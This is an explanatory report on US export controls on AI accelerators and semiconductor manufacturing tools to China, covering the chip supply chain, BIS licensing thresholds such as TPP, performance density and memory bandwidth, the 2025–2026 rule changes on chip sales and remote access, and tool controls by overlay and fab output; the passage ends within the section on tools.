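# Export controls on AI chips and on the tools that make them

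## How an AI chip is made and what an export control is

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. It does this through export controls, which are rules that require a seller to get a government license before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to certain countries or buyers. The measures began in 2018 with individual Chinese companies and widened in October 2022 to whole classes of chips and machines, for buyers anywhere in China. According to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, the US government wants to keep China from getting advanced chips or the ability to produce them, in order to slow Chinese work in computing and AI that could serve both the military and business.

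Controls of this sort work only where buyers have few alternatives, and buyers of AI chips have unusually few. The supply chain has many layers, and in most of them two or three companies hold the bulk of the market. Nearly all of these companies are from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands. The layers also depend on one another. A Chinese company that cannot buy a foreign AI chip can try to have one made in China, but how far it gets depends on the tools that Chinese factories can buy. Much of the policy debate is about whether a control on one layer determines what a control on another achieves.

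### From a design to a data center

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, specializes in the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, which is mostly the multiplication of very large tables of numbers. The biggest designer is Nvidia, an American company that supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). AMD sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to *Data Insights* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

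Nvidia's lead is smaller in China. The market research firm IDC put its share of the Chinese market for data center AI chips at 34 percent in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei, the telecoms company that makes the Ascend accelerators, had 28 percent. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from somewhat over 300,000. Alibaba's chip arm T-Head had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. These shares are based on unit counts, so a weak chip counts as much as a strong one, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it had included.

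An AI accelerator holds tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, which is far too many for a designer to lay out by hand. Engineers instead describe the circuit in code, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the code into a physical layout and checks it for faults before manufacturing begins. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, names three market leaders in this software: Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, and Siemens EDA in both Germany and the United States.

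The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips that other companies design, in factories called fabs. Foundries label each generation of their manufacturing processes, called a node, with a number in nanometers. A smaller number means denser transistors. The number once gave the size of a real feature on the chip, but it no longer does, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and the industry has no standard for assigning it.

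TSMC, of Taiwan, dominates the foundry market. The research firm TrendForce put its share at a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC, China's leading foundry, had 5.4 percent in the same ranking, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The ranking combines revenue from old and new nodes, so SMIC's third place does not measure its position in advanced chips. The Taiwanese journalist 蘇 (2026) reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* that AI server processors kept TSMC's 5, 4 and 3 nanometer lines full. SMIC's growth that quarter came instead from PC makers stocking up early, supporting chips for AI and server networking, and flash memory.

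Processors can now use data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, a mismatch that engineers call the memory wall. The usual solution is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks eight to twelve or more layers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and connects them with thousands of vertical wires through the silicon. The HBM stacks around one Nvidia H100 (a leading accelerator of 2022) deliver a total of 3.35 terabytes per second, while a single ordinary memory module typically delivers 25 gigabytes per second. CSIS describes this as a more than 130-fold gain, which somewhat overstates HBM's advantage because it compares several stacks with one module. Even so, an accelerator without HBM cannot run large models well.

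Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix of South Korea had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung had 33 percent, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Micron, of the United States, accounts for most of the rest. Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment firm Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix.

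China's main contender in this layer is CXMT, a DRAM maker that leads the country's efforts to develop HBM. Its share of the world market is hard to determine from the usual rankings. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) gives TrendForce's DRAM shares for the third quarter of 2026 as 37.8 percent for Samsung, 28.7 percent for SK Hynix and 20.6 percent for Micron. Subtracting the sales of three Taiwanese makers from the remainder leaves about a tenth of the market, most of which is presumably CXMT's. The other large Chinese memory company, YMTC, makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off and is not the type that supplies data to an accelerator's processor.

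Packaging connects the processor to its memory. In an AI chip, the processor and several HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin base with wiring fine enough to carry data between them at full speed. TSMC does much of this work for Nvidia. Packaging can also join several smaller chips into one product, which the Congressional Research Service lists as one way to get around limits on individual chips. China has a larger role in packaging than in the earlier steps. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counts four Chinese firms among the ten largest contract packaging and testing companies by 2024 revenue.

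Accelerators then go into servers, and thousands of servers go into a data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, so it understates what Chinese developers can use. There is also a gap between individual data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

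### The tools behind the chips

A fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimeters across, and builds dozens of large chips on it at once, layer by layer. For each layer, it deposits a film of material, prints a pattern over the film, cuts the pattern into the film, then cleans, flattens and measures the result. An advanced chip goes through many rounds of this and spends months in the fab. Each step has its own machines, made by companies called toolmakers.

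Lithography is the printing step. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The lithography tool then shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto the wafer. A developer washes away part of the resist, leaving a stencil for the next step. ASML, of the Netherlands, is by far the largest maker of lithography tools, followed by Nikon and Canon of Japan. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, is the leading maker of the machines that coat and develop the resist.

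How fine a pattern the tool can print depends on the color of its light. The standard formula is:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest half-pitch a lithography tool can print is k₁ × λ / NA. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ reflects the quality of the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools use 193-nanometer light and hold a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Their limit is about 36 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools use 13.5-nanometer light. With an NA of 0.33, their limit is about 10 nanometers.

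EUV machines are hard to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the whole optical path sits in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The light comes from droplets of molten tin that a laser turns into plasma. Only ASML sells these machines, and it has never sold one to China. Chinese fabs do have immersion DUV tools, and they can use them to print features finer than one exposure allows by splitting a layer's pattern over several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. TSMC used it for its early 7 nanometer chips, and CSIS recounts that SMIC used it for the 7 nanometer processor in a 2023 Huawei phone.

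Etching carves the stencil's pattern into the film beneath. Wet etching uses liquid chemicals, which etch sideways as well as down. Dry etching uses a plasma, a gas of charged particles. An electric field drives the particles straight into the wafer, so they cut narrow trenches with steep walls. Advanced chipmaking relies mainly on dry etching. The leading suppliers are Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Two Chinese companies, Naura and AMEC, each had around 5 percent of the world market for dry etch tools in 2024, according to CSET.

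Deposition adds material to the wafer, while etching removes it. In chemical vapor deposition, gases react on the hot wafer and leave a solid film. In physical vapor deposition, the tool knocks atoms off a block of metal and they settle on the wafer. Atomic layer deposition builds the film one layer of atoms at a time. It is slow, but it coats deep, narrow holes evenly, and the most advanced chips depend on it. Applied Materials and Lam Research are also strong in deposition. A fab that replaces one EUV exposure with several DUV passes needs more etching and deposition to make the same chip, so the supply of these tools matters more to a country without EUV.

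The last two groups are polishing tools and inspection and measurement tools. Polishing tools flatten the wafer between layers, dozens of times in all. Inspection and measurement tools detect defects and check that each layer is aligned with the one below. KLA, an American company, is the leading supplier of inspection and measurement tools. The table gives CSET's figures for shares of worldwide tool revenue in 2024, except where it notes another year.

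| Type of tool | Leading countries | China's share | Main Chinese toolmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | Negligible; 4% in i-line tools, an older type | SMEE |
| Dry etching | United States 59%, Japan 29% | 11% | Naura, AMEC |
| Deposition, all types | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | 7%; under 1% in atomic layer deposition | Naura, Piotech, AMEC |
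| Polishing | United States 60% | Almost 11% (2023) | Hwatsing |
| Fabrication tools for advanced packaging | United States 65%, Japan 15% | 7% | Naura, AMEC |

China's share of the world market for deposition tools was 2 percent in 2019, and its share for dry etching tools has risen by nine percentage points since then. Chinese tools probably make up a good deal more of the equipment in Chinese fabs, which these figures don't measure. CSET itself warns that market share lags behind what a company can build. As of the end of 2026, the figures are also two years old.

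Chipmaking tools in turn depend on their parts. ASML gets most of the light sources for its lithography machines from Cymer, a California company it owns, and the mirrors for its EUV machines from Zeiss in Germany. Other tools need vacuum pumps, valves, power supplies and control systems, many of them made by American and Japanese specialists. A Chinese toolmaker that cannot buy such parts has to develop them too. CSIS interprets the October 2022 controls as deliberately targeting each layer, from chips to the tools and software for making them, and on to the components for making those tools. After a sale, tools still need repairs, spare parts, calibration and software updates, often from the company that built them.

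### What BIS does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, deals with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS lists the more sensitive ones on the Commerce Control List and gives each type a classification number. Whether a sale needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A machine that needs no license when sold to a fab making simple chips may need one when sold to a fab next door that makes advanced chips.

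When a sale requires a license, the exporter applies to BIS, which can approve or refuse it. The outcome depends largely on the review policy BIS has set for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, though BIS clarified in October 2023 that approvals are still possible. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application without presuming denial. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still required a license, but by May BIS had reportedly approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

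The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also take part in licensing decisions. When they disagree with BIS, the dispute goes to a committee that BIS chairs, which in the Congressional Research Service's view gives the bureau much influence over the result. BIS can act more quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a license for certain sales without a public rule. It can also name a factory in China as a validated end user, which lets suppliers ship approved items there without a license for each delivery. Samsung and SK Hynix ran their Chinese plants on that basis until the end of 2025.

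The Entity List names foreign organizations that the US government judges to be involved, or likely to become involved, in activities against American security or foreign policy. Exporting to them requires a license, which BIS usually refuses. Huawei, SMIC and YMTC are on the list, but the terms differ from entry to entry. The original guidance for SMIC restricted technology for nodes of 10 nanometers and below and allowed case-by-case review for older nodes such as 14 nanometers. Huawei's 2019 entry was close to a blanket refusal until 2020, when BIS made licenses possible for fourth-generation mobile technology.

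Listing organizations by name also leaves gaps, because a listed organization's sister company or new subsidiary can fall outside the restrictions. CXMT is not on the list and can still buy American tools. The Congressional Research Service notes that several fabs with ties to Huawei are also missing, although industry experts had told BIS about them. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it as part of trade talks with Beijing.

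The foreign direct product rule extends US controls beyond exports from the United States by letting BIS require a license for items that companies in other countries make with US technology or tools. The Netherlands and Japan have their own licensing systems for some chipmaking tools, with different terms and no public equivalent of the Entity List for China.

### The main steps, 2018 to 2026

Most of these entries follow the chronology of the Congressional Research Service.

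| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | BIS puts the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. |
| May 2019 | BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List. |
| May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign fabs make for Huawei. |
| December 2020 | BIS adds SMIC to the Entity List. |
| October 2022 | BIS issues the first China-wide controls on advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. |
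| 2023–2024 | Japan and the Netherlands introduce license requirements for more chipmaking tools. |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip thresholds, which catches models that Nvidia had modified for China, and revises the tool controls. |
| December 2024 | BIS controls HBM, widens its reach over foreign-made tools and adds 140 entities to the list. |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. |
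| April 2025 | BIS requires a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, and at first refuses it. |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| August 2025 | BIS reverses itself on the H20, on terms that give the US government 15 percent of proceeds. |
| September 2025 | BIS issues the rule on companies half owned by listed ones. |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends that rule for a year, and later until January 10, 2027. |
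| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. |
| November 2026 | BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, restricts remote access to US chips and sets license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion. |

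## Which AI chips and data centers need a license

BIS sets numerical limits for AI chips instead of listing banned ones, and any chip that reaches the limits needs a license for China, whoever designed it. In 2023 and again in 2025, BIS changed what it measured after Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just inside the existing limits. In 2026, it made some chips above the limits eligible for approval and extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

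### The 2022 test

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it met two conditions at once:

bit length × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800

bandwidth to other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a raw count would depend on which length its maker chose to quote. Multiplying the count by the bit length removes most of that difference. Nvidia's A100, its leading accelerator of 2020, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying either count, in trillions, by its bit length gives 4,992.

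The bandwidth condition counted data moving in both directions over every connection except those to memory. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results constantly, so slow links leave processors idle. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions and needed a license. It moves 600 gigabytes per second over NVLink, the company's own link between accelerators, and another 64 over the standard connection to the rest of the server.

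Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut to 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the same cut to the newer H100 to make the H800. The H800 scored 15,832 on processing performance, more than three times the limit, but its connections had a total bandwidth of only 528 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a license. Chinese developers still trained large models despite the slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, using software its engineers had written to keep the chips computing while data moved between them.

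### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS dropped the bandwidth condition a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It kept the limit of 4,800 on processing performance, which it now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure, performance density:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

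MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Data sheets count that as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet times the bit length, at whichever bit length gives the highest result. BIS uses the speed for "dense" calculations. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data.

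The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. BIS counts only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a designer cannot lower a chip's density by adding cheap, older silicon.

The table applies the formulas to Nvidia's published specifications. The H20's density is based on an assumed die area of 814 square millimeters, because analysts generally believe that the chip uses the full H100 die.

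| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Bandwidth to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 664 | 2,039 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 528 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 1,028 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 1,028 | 4,800 |

The 2023 rule combined the two measures into several tiers for data center chips going to China:

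| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,799 | 5.92 or more | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 to 5.91 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 to 5.91 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Any other combination | | Nothing under this test |

The notice tier was meant for chips just below the main limit, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. After receiving a notice, BIS decides whether the exporter must apply for a license. The rule also exempted many chips for consumer products.

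With the bandwidth condition gone, the A800 and H800 both needed licenses on TPP alone. The density measure addressed a different workaround, in which a company could split one large accelerator into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and have the buyer connect them. Nvidia's L4, a small data center chip, has a TPP of only about 1,940, but its die is so small that its density is about 6.6, which puts it in the strictest tier.

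To avoid these tiers, a designer has to spread modest performance over a lot of expensive silicon. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs more than 1,500 square millimeters of modern silicon to avoid the notice requirement, nearly twice the area of the largest die a lithography tool can print in one exposure.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

Nvidia's next set of chips for China fell just under the 2023 thresholds. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the density limit tightens from 3.2 to 1.6, and its density is 2.9. The L20 also meets the 3.2 limit, with a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.1. The L2 has a density above 5, but no density limit applies to it because its TPP of 1,544 is under 1,600. Nvidia also reduced the TPP of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China from about 5,280 to about 4,710.

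This was legal. Buyers pay for performance, so the most valuable chip a company can sell without a license is the fastest one the rule allows. Making one is also fairly cheap, because the designer can switch off parts of an existing chip instead of designing a new one. The designer can also improve anything the rule does not measure. Nvidia, for example, cut the H20's TPP to 15 percent of the H100's but gave it more memory bandwidth than the H100 has.

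BIS could judge each new chip individually instead of relying on a published limit. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, came close to promising this in December 2023, when she warned that if a company redesigned an AI chip to get around a limit, she would control it the very next day. BIS did not restrict the H20 until April 2025. A published limit also has advantages. An exporter can check it before signing a contract, a customs officer can check it against a data sheet, and the result does not depend on who is lobbying BIS at the time.

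### Whether to measure memory

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two. BIS did this by letter and did not publish the limits as a general rule. Policy analysts and the press have given them as follows, with any one enough to require a license:

memory bandwidth ≥ 1,400 gigabytes per second

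bandwidth to other chips ≥ 1,100 gigabytes per second

the two added together ≥ 1,700 gigabytes per second

The H20 far exceeds the limits on memory bandwidth, at 4,000, and on combined bandwidth, at 5,028. Its bandwidth to other chips, at 1,028, is slightly under the limit. The combined limit stops a designer from giving up a little of one kind of bandwidth to keep a lot of the other.

The case for measuring memory is that a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the H20 can read all 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second, and the H100 about 48 times. With a single user, the H20 could therefore generate text faster than the H100 despite having less than a sixth of its TPP.

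The H20's advantage shrinks as users are added, because a chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. Each parameter takes about two operations per user, so the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 simultaneous users. The H100 reaches its limit at about 295, when it produces more than six times as much text as the H20. This simplified calculation leaves out the memory bandwidth used by each user's conversation, a factor that favors the H20 when conversations are long. It still shows why TPP alone understated the H20's ability to run models, and why TPP remains the better guide for training, which involves much more arithmetic for each byte read.

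Measuring memory also makes the chip controls consistent with the controls on parts. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of standalone HBM to China, partly to limit what Chinese accelerators could do. Nvidia's H20 contains 96 gigabytes of HBM. If BIS had kept ignoring memory in finished chips, Chinese companies could still have bought HBM inside Nvidia products when they could no longer buy it for their own accelerators.

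One argument against limiting memory bandwidth is that it is useful for much besides AI, including games and scientific simulation, so a low limit affects more products. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, at 1,792 gigabytes per second, exceeds the limit of 1,400. Another argument is that designers get one more limit they can build chips to fall just below. Later in 2025 Nvidia offered China the RTX 6000D, which used ordinary graphics memory and had a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, according to Reuters. The limit was still largely effective in this case, since the new chip had only about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth.

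### The January 2026 test

BIS began approving H20 sales in August 2025, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. A quarter of the proceeds would go to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The new test followed in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip going to China or Macau gets case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if it meets both of these conditions:

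TPP < 21,000

total DRAM bandwidth < 6,500 gigabytes per second

Total DRAM bandwidth means the speed of all the memory attached to the chip, whether HBM or a cheaper type. The 2023 tiers still determine whether a chip needs a license, and the new limits determine how BIS reviews the application. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800, qualifies for the easier review, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000 and its memory bandwidth is about 8,000.

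This time BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing chips. Its rule gives two examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The limits are just high enough to include the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

The rule also makes it hard to design a new chip for this route. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Exports of a model to China and Macau also cannot exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, measured in TPP, so the limit for a chip sold only in China is zero. The H20 is within both numerical limits, but on a literal reading it fails these conditions.

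The exporter must also promise in its application that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. It must also promise that the buyer will screen its customers to keep military users and listed companies from accessing the chips remotely. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips match the application.

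The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China to qualify. If a seller ships them from anywhere else, the presumption of denial still applies. BIS expected the change to add about 100 license applications a year.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Whether a chip needs a license depends on its specifications, its destination and its buyer. In October 2023 BIS extended the license requirement to dozens of countries besides China, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. It also began requiring a license to sell controlled chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example.

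In the Biden administration's last days, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, among others. Exceptions would have spared most sales to about 18 close allies. China and other countries under a US arms embargo would still have faced a presumption of denial.

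Most countries fell in between, each with a limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met security standards could have built data centers beyond that limit. The rule also placed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. These controls applied only to the most advanced models, and only if their developers had not released the weights.

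The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would write a replacement, which took a year and a half. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were unsure how much of the old rule still applied, because parts of it had restated earlier guidance. BIS (2026) clarified in guidance of May 31 that companies headquartered in China still needed a license wherever they were located, because that requirement was older than the rule.

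### Renting chips abroad

Data centers outside China could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and sell time on them to Chinese customers, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip in Malaysia could still rent one there. The law firm Wiley traces this gap to 2009 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That year BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it took the same position in 2014.

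TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how one company, Megaspeed International, equipped data centers in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars and rented out the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. As long as Chinese developers could rent chips abroad, controls on chip sales limited where they could do their computing more than how much they could do.

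BIS narrowed the gap on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A seller now needs a license for advanced chips going to a data center anywhere if it knows the data center will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. In US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. BIS reviews these license applications case by case.

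"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP across all the chips involved, which is about 758 H200s or 330 B200s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 come to about 32 million. But the limit applies to computing capacity, not to total computing over time. Training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 757 H200s could supply in about five months of continuous use while staying under the limit. Newer leading models need far more computing than V3, so the limit restricts them more tightly.

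Like the chip limits, this limit gives operators a reason to stay just below it, for instance by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites. BIS anticipated this and counts linked data centers as one if they share resources and balance work. Public comments on the rule are due by January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider using them to address both the 12 million figure and the way BIS adds up sites.

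The license requirement also applies after the first sale. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP of capacity to Chinese companies, its owner or operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions," a phrase that does not specify the penalty.

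The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show each user. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. These systems are among the main uses of AI computing at China's big shopping and social media companies, so the exemption spares a good deal of existing business. It also makes the rule harder to enforce, because the same accelerators can run a recommender system one day and train a language model the next, and inspectors could not tell which from the hardware.

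### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for data centers with no Chinese customers, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted to forbidden buyers. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales, so an American cloud company can keep equipping its data centers in Malaysia without a license for each shipment. The remote-access rule still applies if one of those data centers rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system.

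The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, and restored the earlier country-based license requirements. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS also made it harder for certain chip designers to have advanced chips made by foreign foundries.

BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and then consults other departments, but in its press release BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing this one. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called that unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to comply. Commerce will still have to enforce the rule, and the rule's effect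 will depend largely on how many of the rentals BIS licenses.

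## Which chipmaking tools need a license

BIS combines four kinds of control on chipmaking tools, based on the tool's specifications, what the buyer's fab makes, who the buyer is, and whether Americans help deliver or service the tool. Specifications alone are not enough because most machines that work on 7 nanometer chips can also work on 28 nanometer ones, which many Chinese fabs may lawfully make with American tools. AI chips are easier to classify because BIS can score a chip from its data sheet, and the score doesn't depend on where the chip goes.

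Much of this structure dates from October 2022. According to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS put certain tools on its control list that month and restricted goods for making advanced chips in China. The bureau also restricted goods for making the tools themselves.

### Tools that need a license for any buyer in China

Tools that are useful almost only for advanced chips need a license for every fab in China. The list includes all EUV machines, the most accurate immersion DUV machines, and deposition and etching tools with narrowly defined abilities. One entry covers atomic layer deposition tools that fill channels less than 40 nanometers wide with tungsten. A toolmaker can check such limits against its own data, and a buyer can't avoid the license requirement by lying about its plans.

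This control does not cover the many tools that work equally well on old and new nodes. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* calls these tools "node-agnostic." BIS also controls some of them, but only for certain fabs and buyers.

Only some scanners, the lithography tools that do the finest printing, need a license. BIS sorts them by resolution and overlay. The controls cover scanners that can print features of 45 nanometers or less in a single exposure. Immersion scanners can print features as small as about 36 nanometers, well within that range, but the best scanners that use the same light without water reach only about 52 nanometers.

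Overlay measures how accurately a scanner aligns a new pattern with one it printed earlier on the same wafer. A smaller number means better alignment. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets the limits in the table. According to CSIS, officials set the stricter limit to cover ASML's NXT:2000i and anything better.

| Overlay | ASML immersion models | When US rules require a license |
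|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and newer | For any buyer in China |
| Over 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | For fabs that make advanced chips and for certain listed companies |
| Over 2.40 nm | Older models, such as the NXT:1965Ci | Not because of the scanner's specifications |

Overlay matters most in multi-patterning, where each pass has to line up with the one before. In a typical 7 nanometer process, the finest metal lines repeat about every 40 nanometers, which leaves gaps of about 20 nanometers. An overlay error of 2.4 nanometers takes up 12 percent of that gap. In a 28 nanometer process, where the lines repeat about every 90 nanometers, the same error takes up about 5 percent of the gap.

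The limits make multi-patterning harder but still possible. ASML rates the overlay of the NXT:2000i, which needs a license for all of China, at 1.4 nanometers, and that of the NXT:1980i, which does not need one for all of China, at 1.6. Because this difference is so small, what Chinese fabs achieve with older scanners depends heavily on their engineers and their other tools.

### What the fab makes

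A fab's products can also trigger a license requirement. BIS defines three kinds of advanced chip, and a fab in China that makes any of them faces much tighter restrictions.

| Type of chip | What counts as advanced, as of December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | A node of 16/14 nm or below, or any three-dimensional transistor design |
| NAND flash memory | 128 or more layers of memory cells |
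| DRAM | A memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers, or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter |

The DRAM test used to be a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less. BIS replaced it because a fab could arrange its memory cells more compactly, or stack them, without reducing the half-pitch. CXMT had reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall outside the October 2022 limit, according to the Congressional Research Service.

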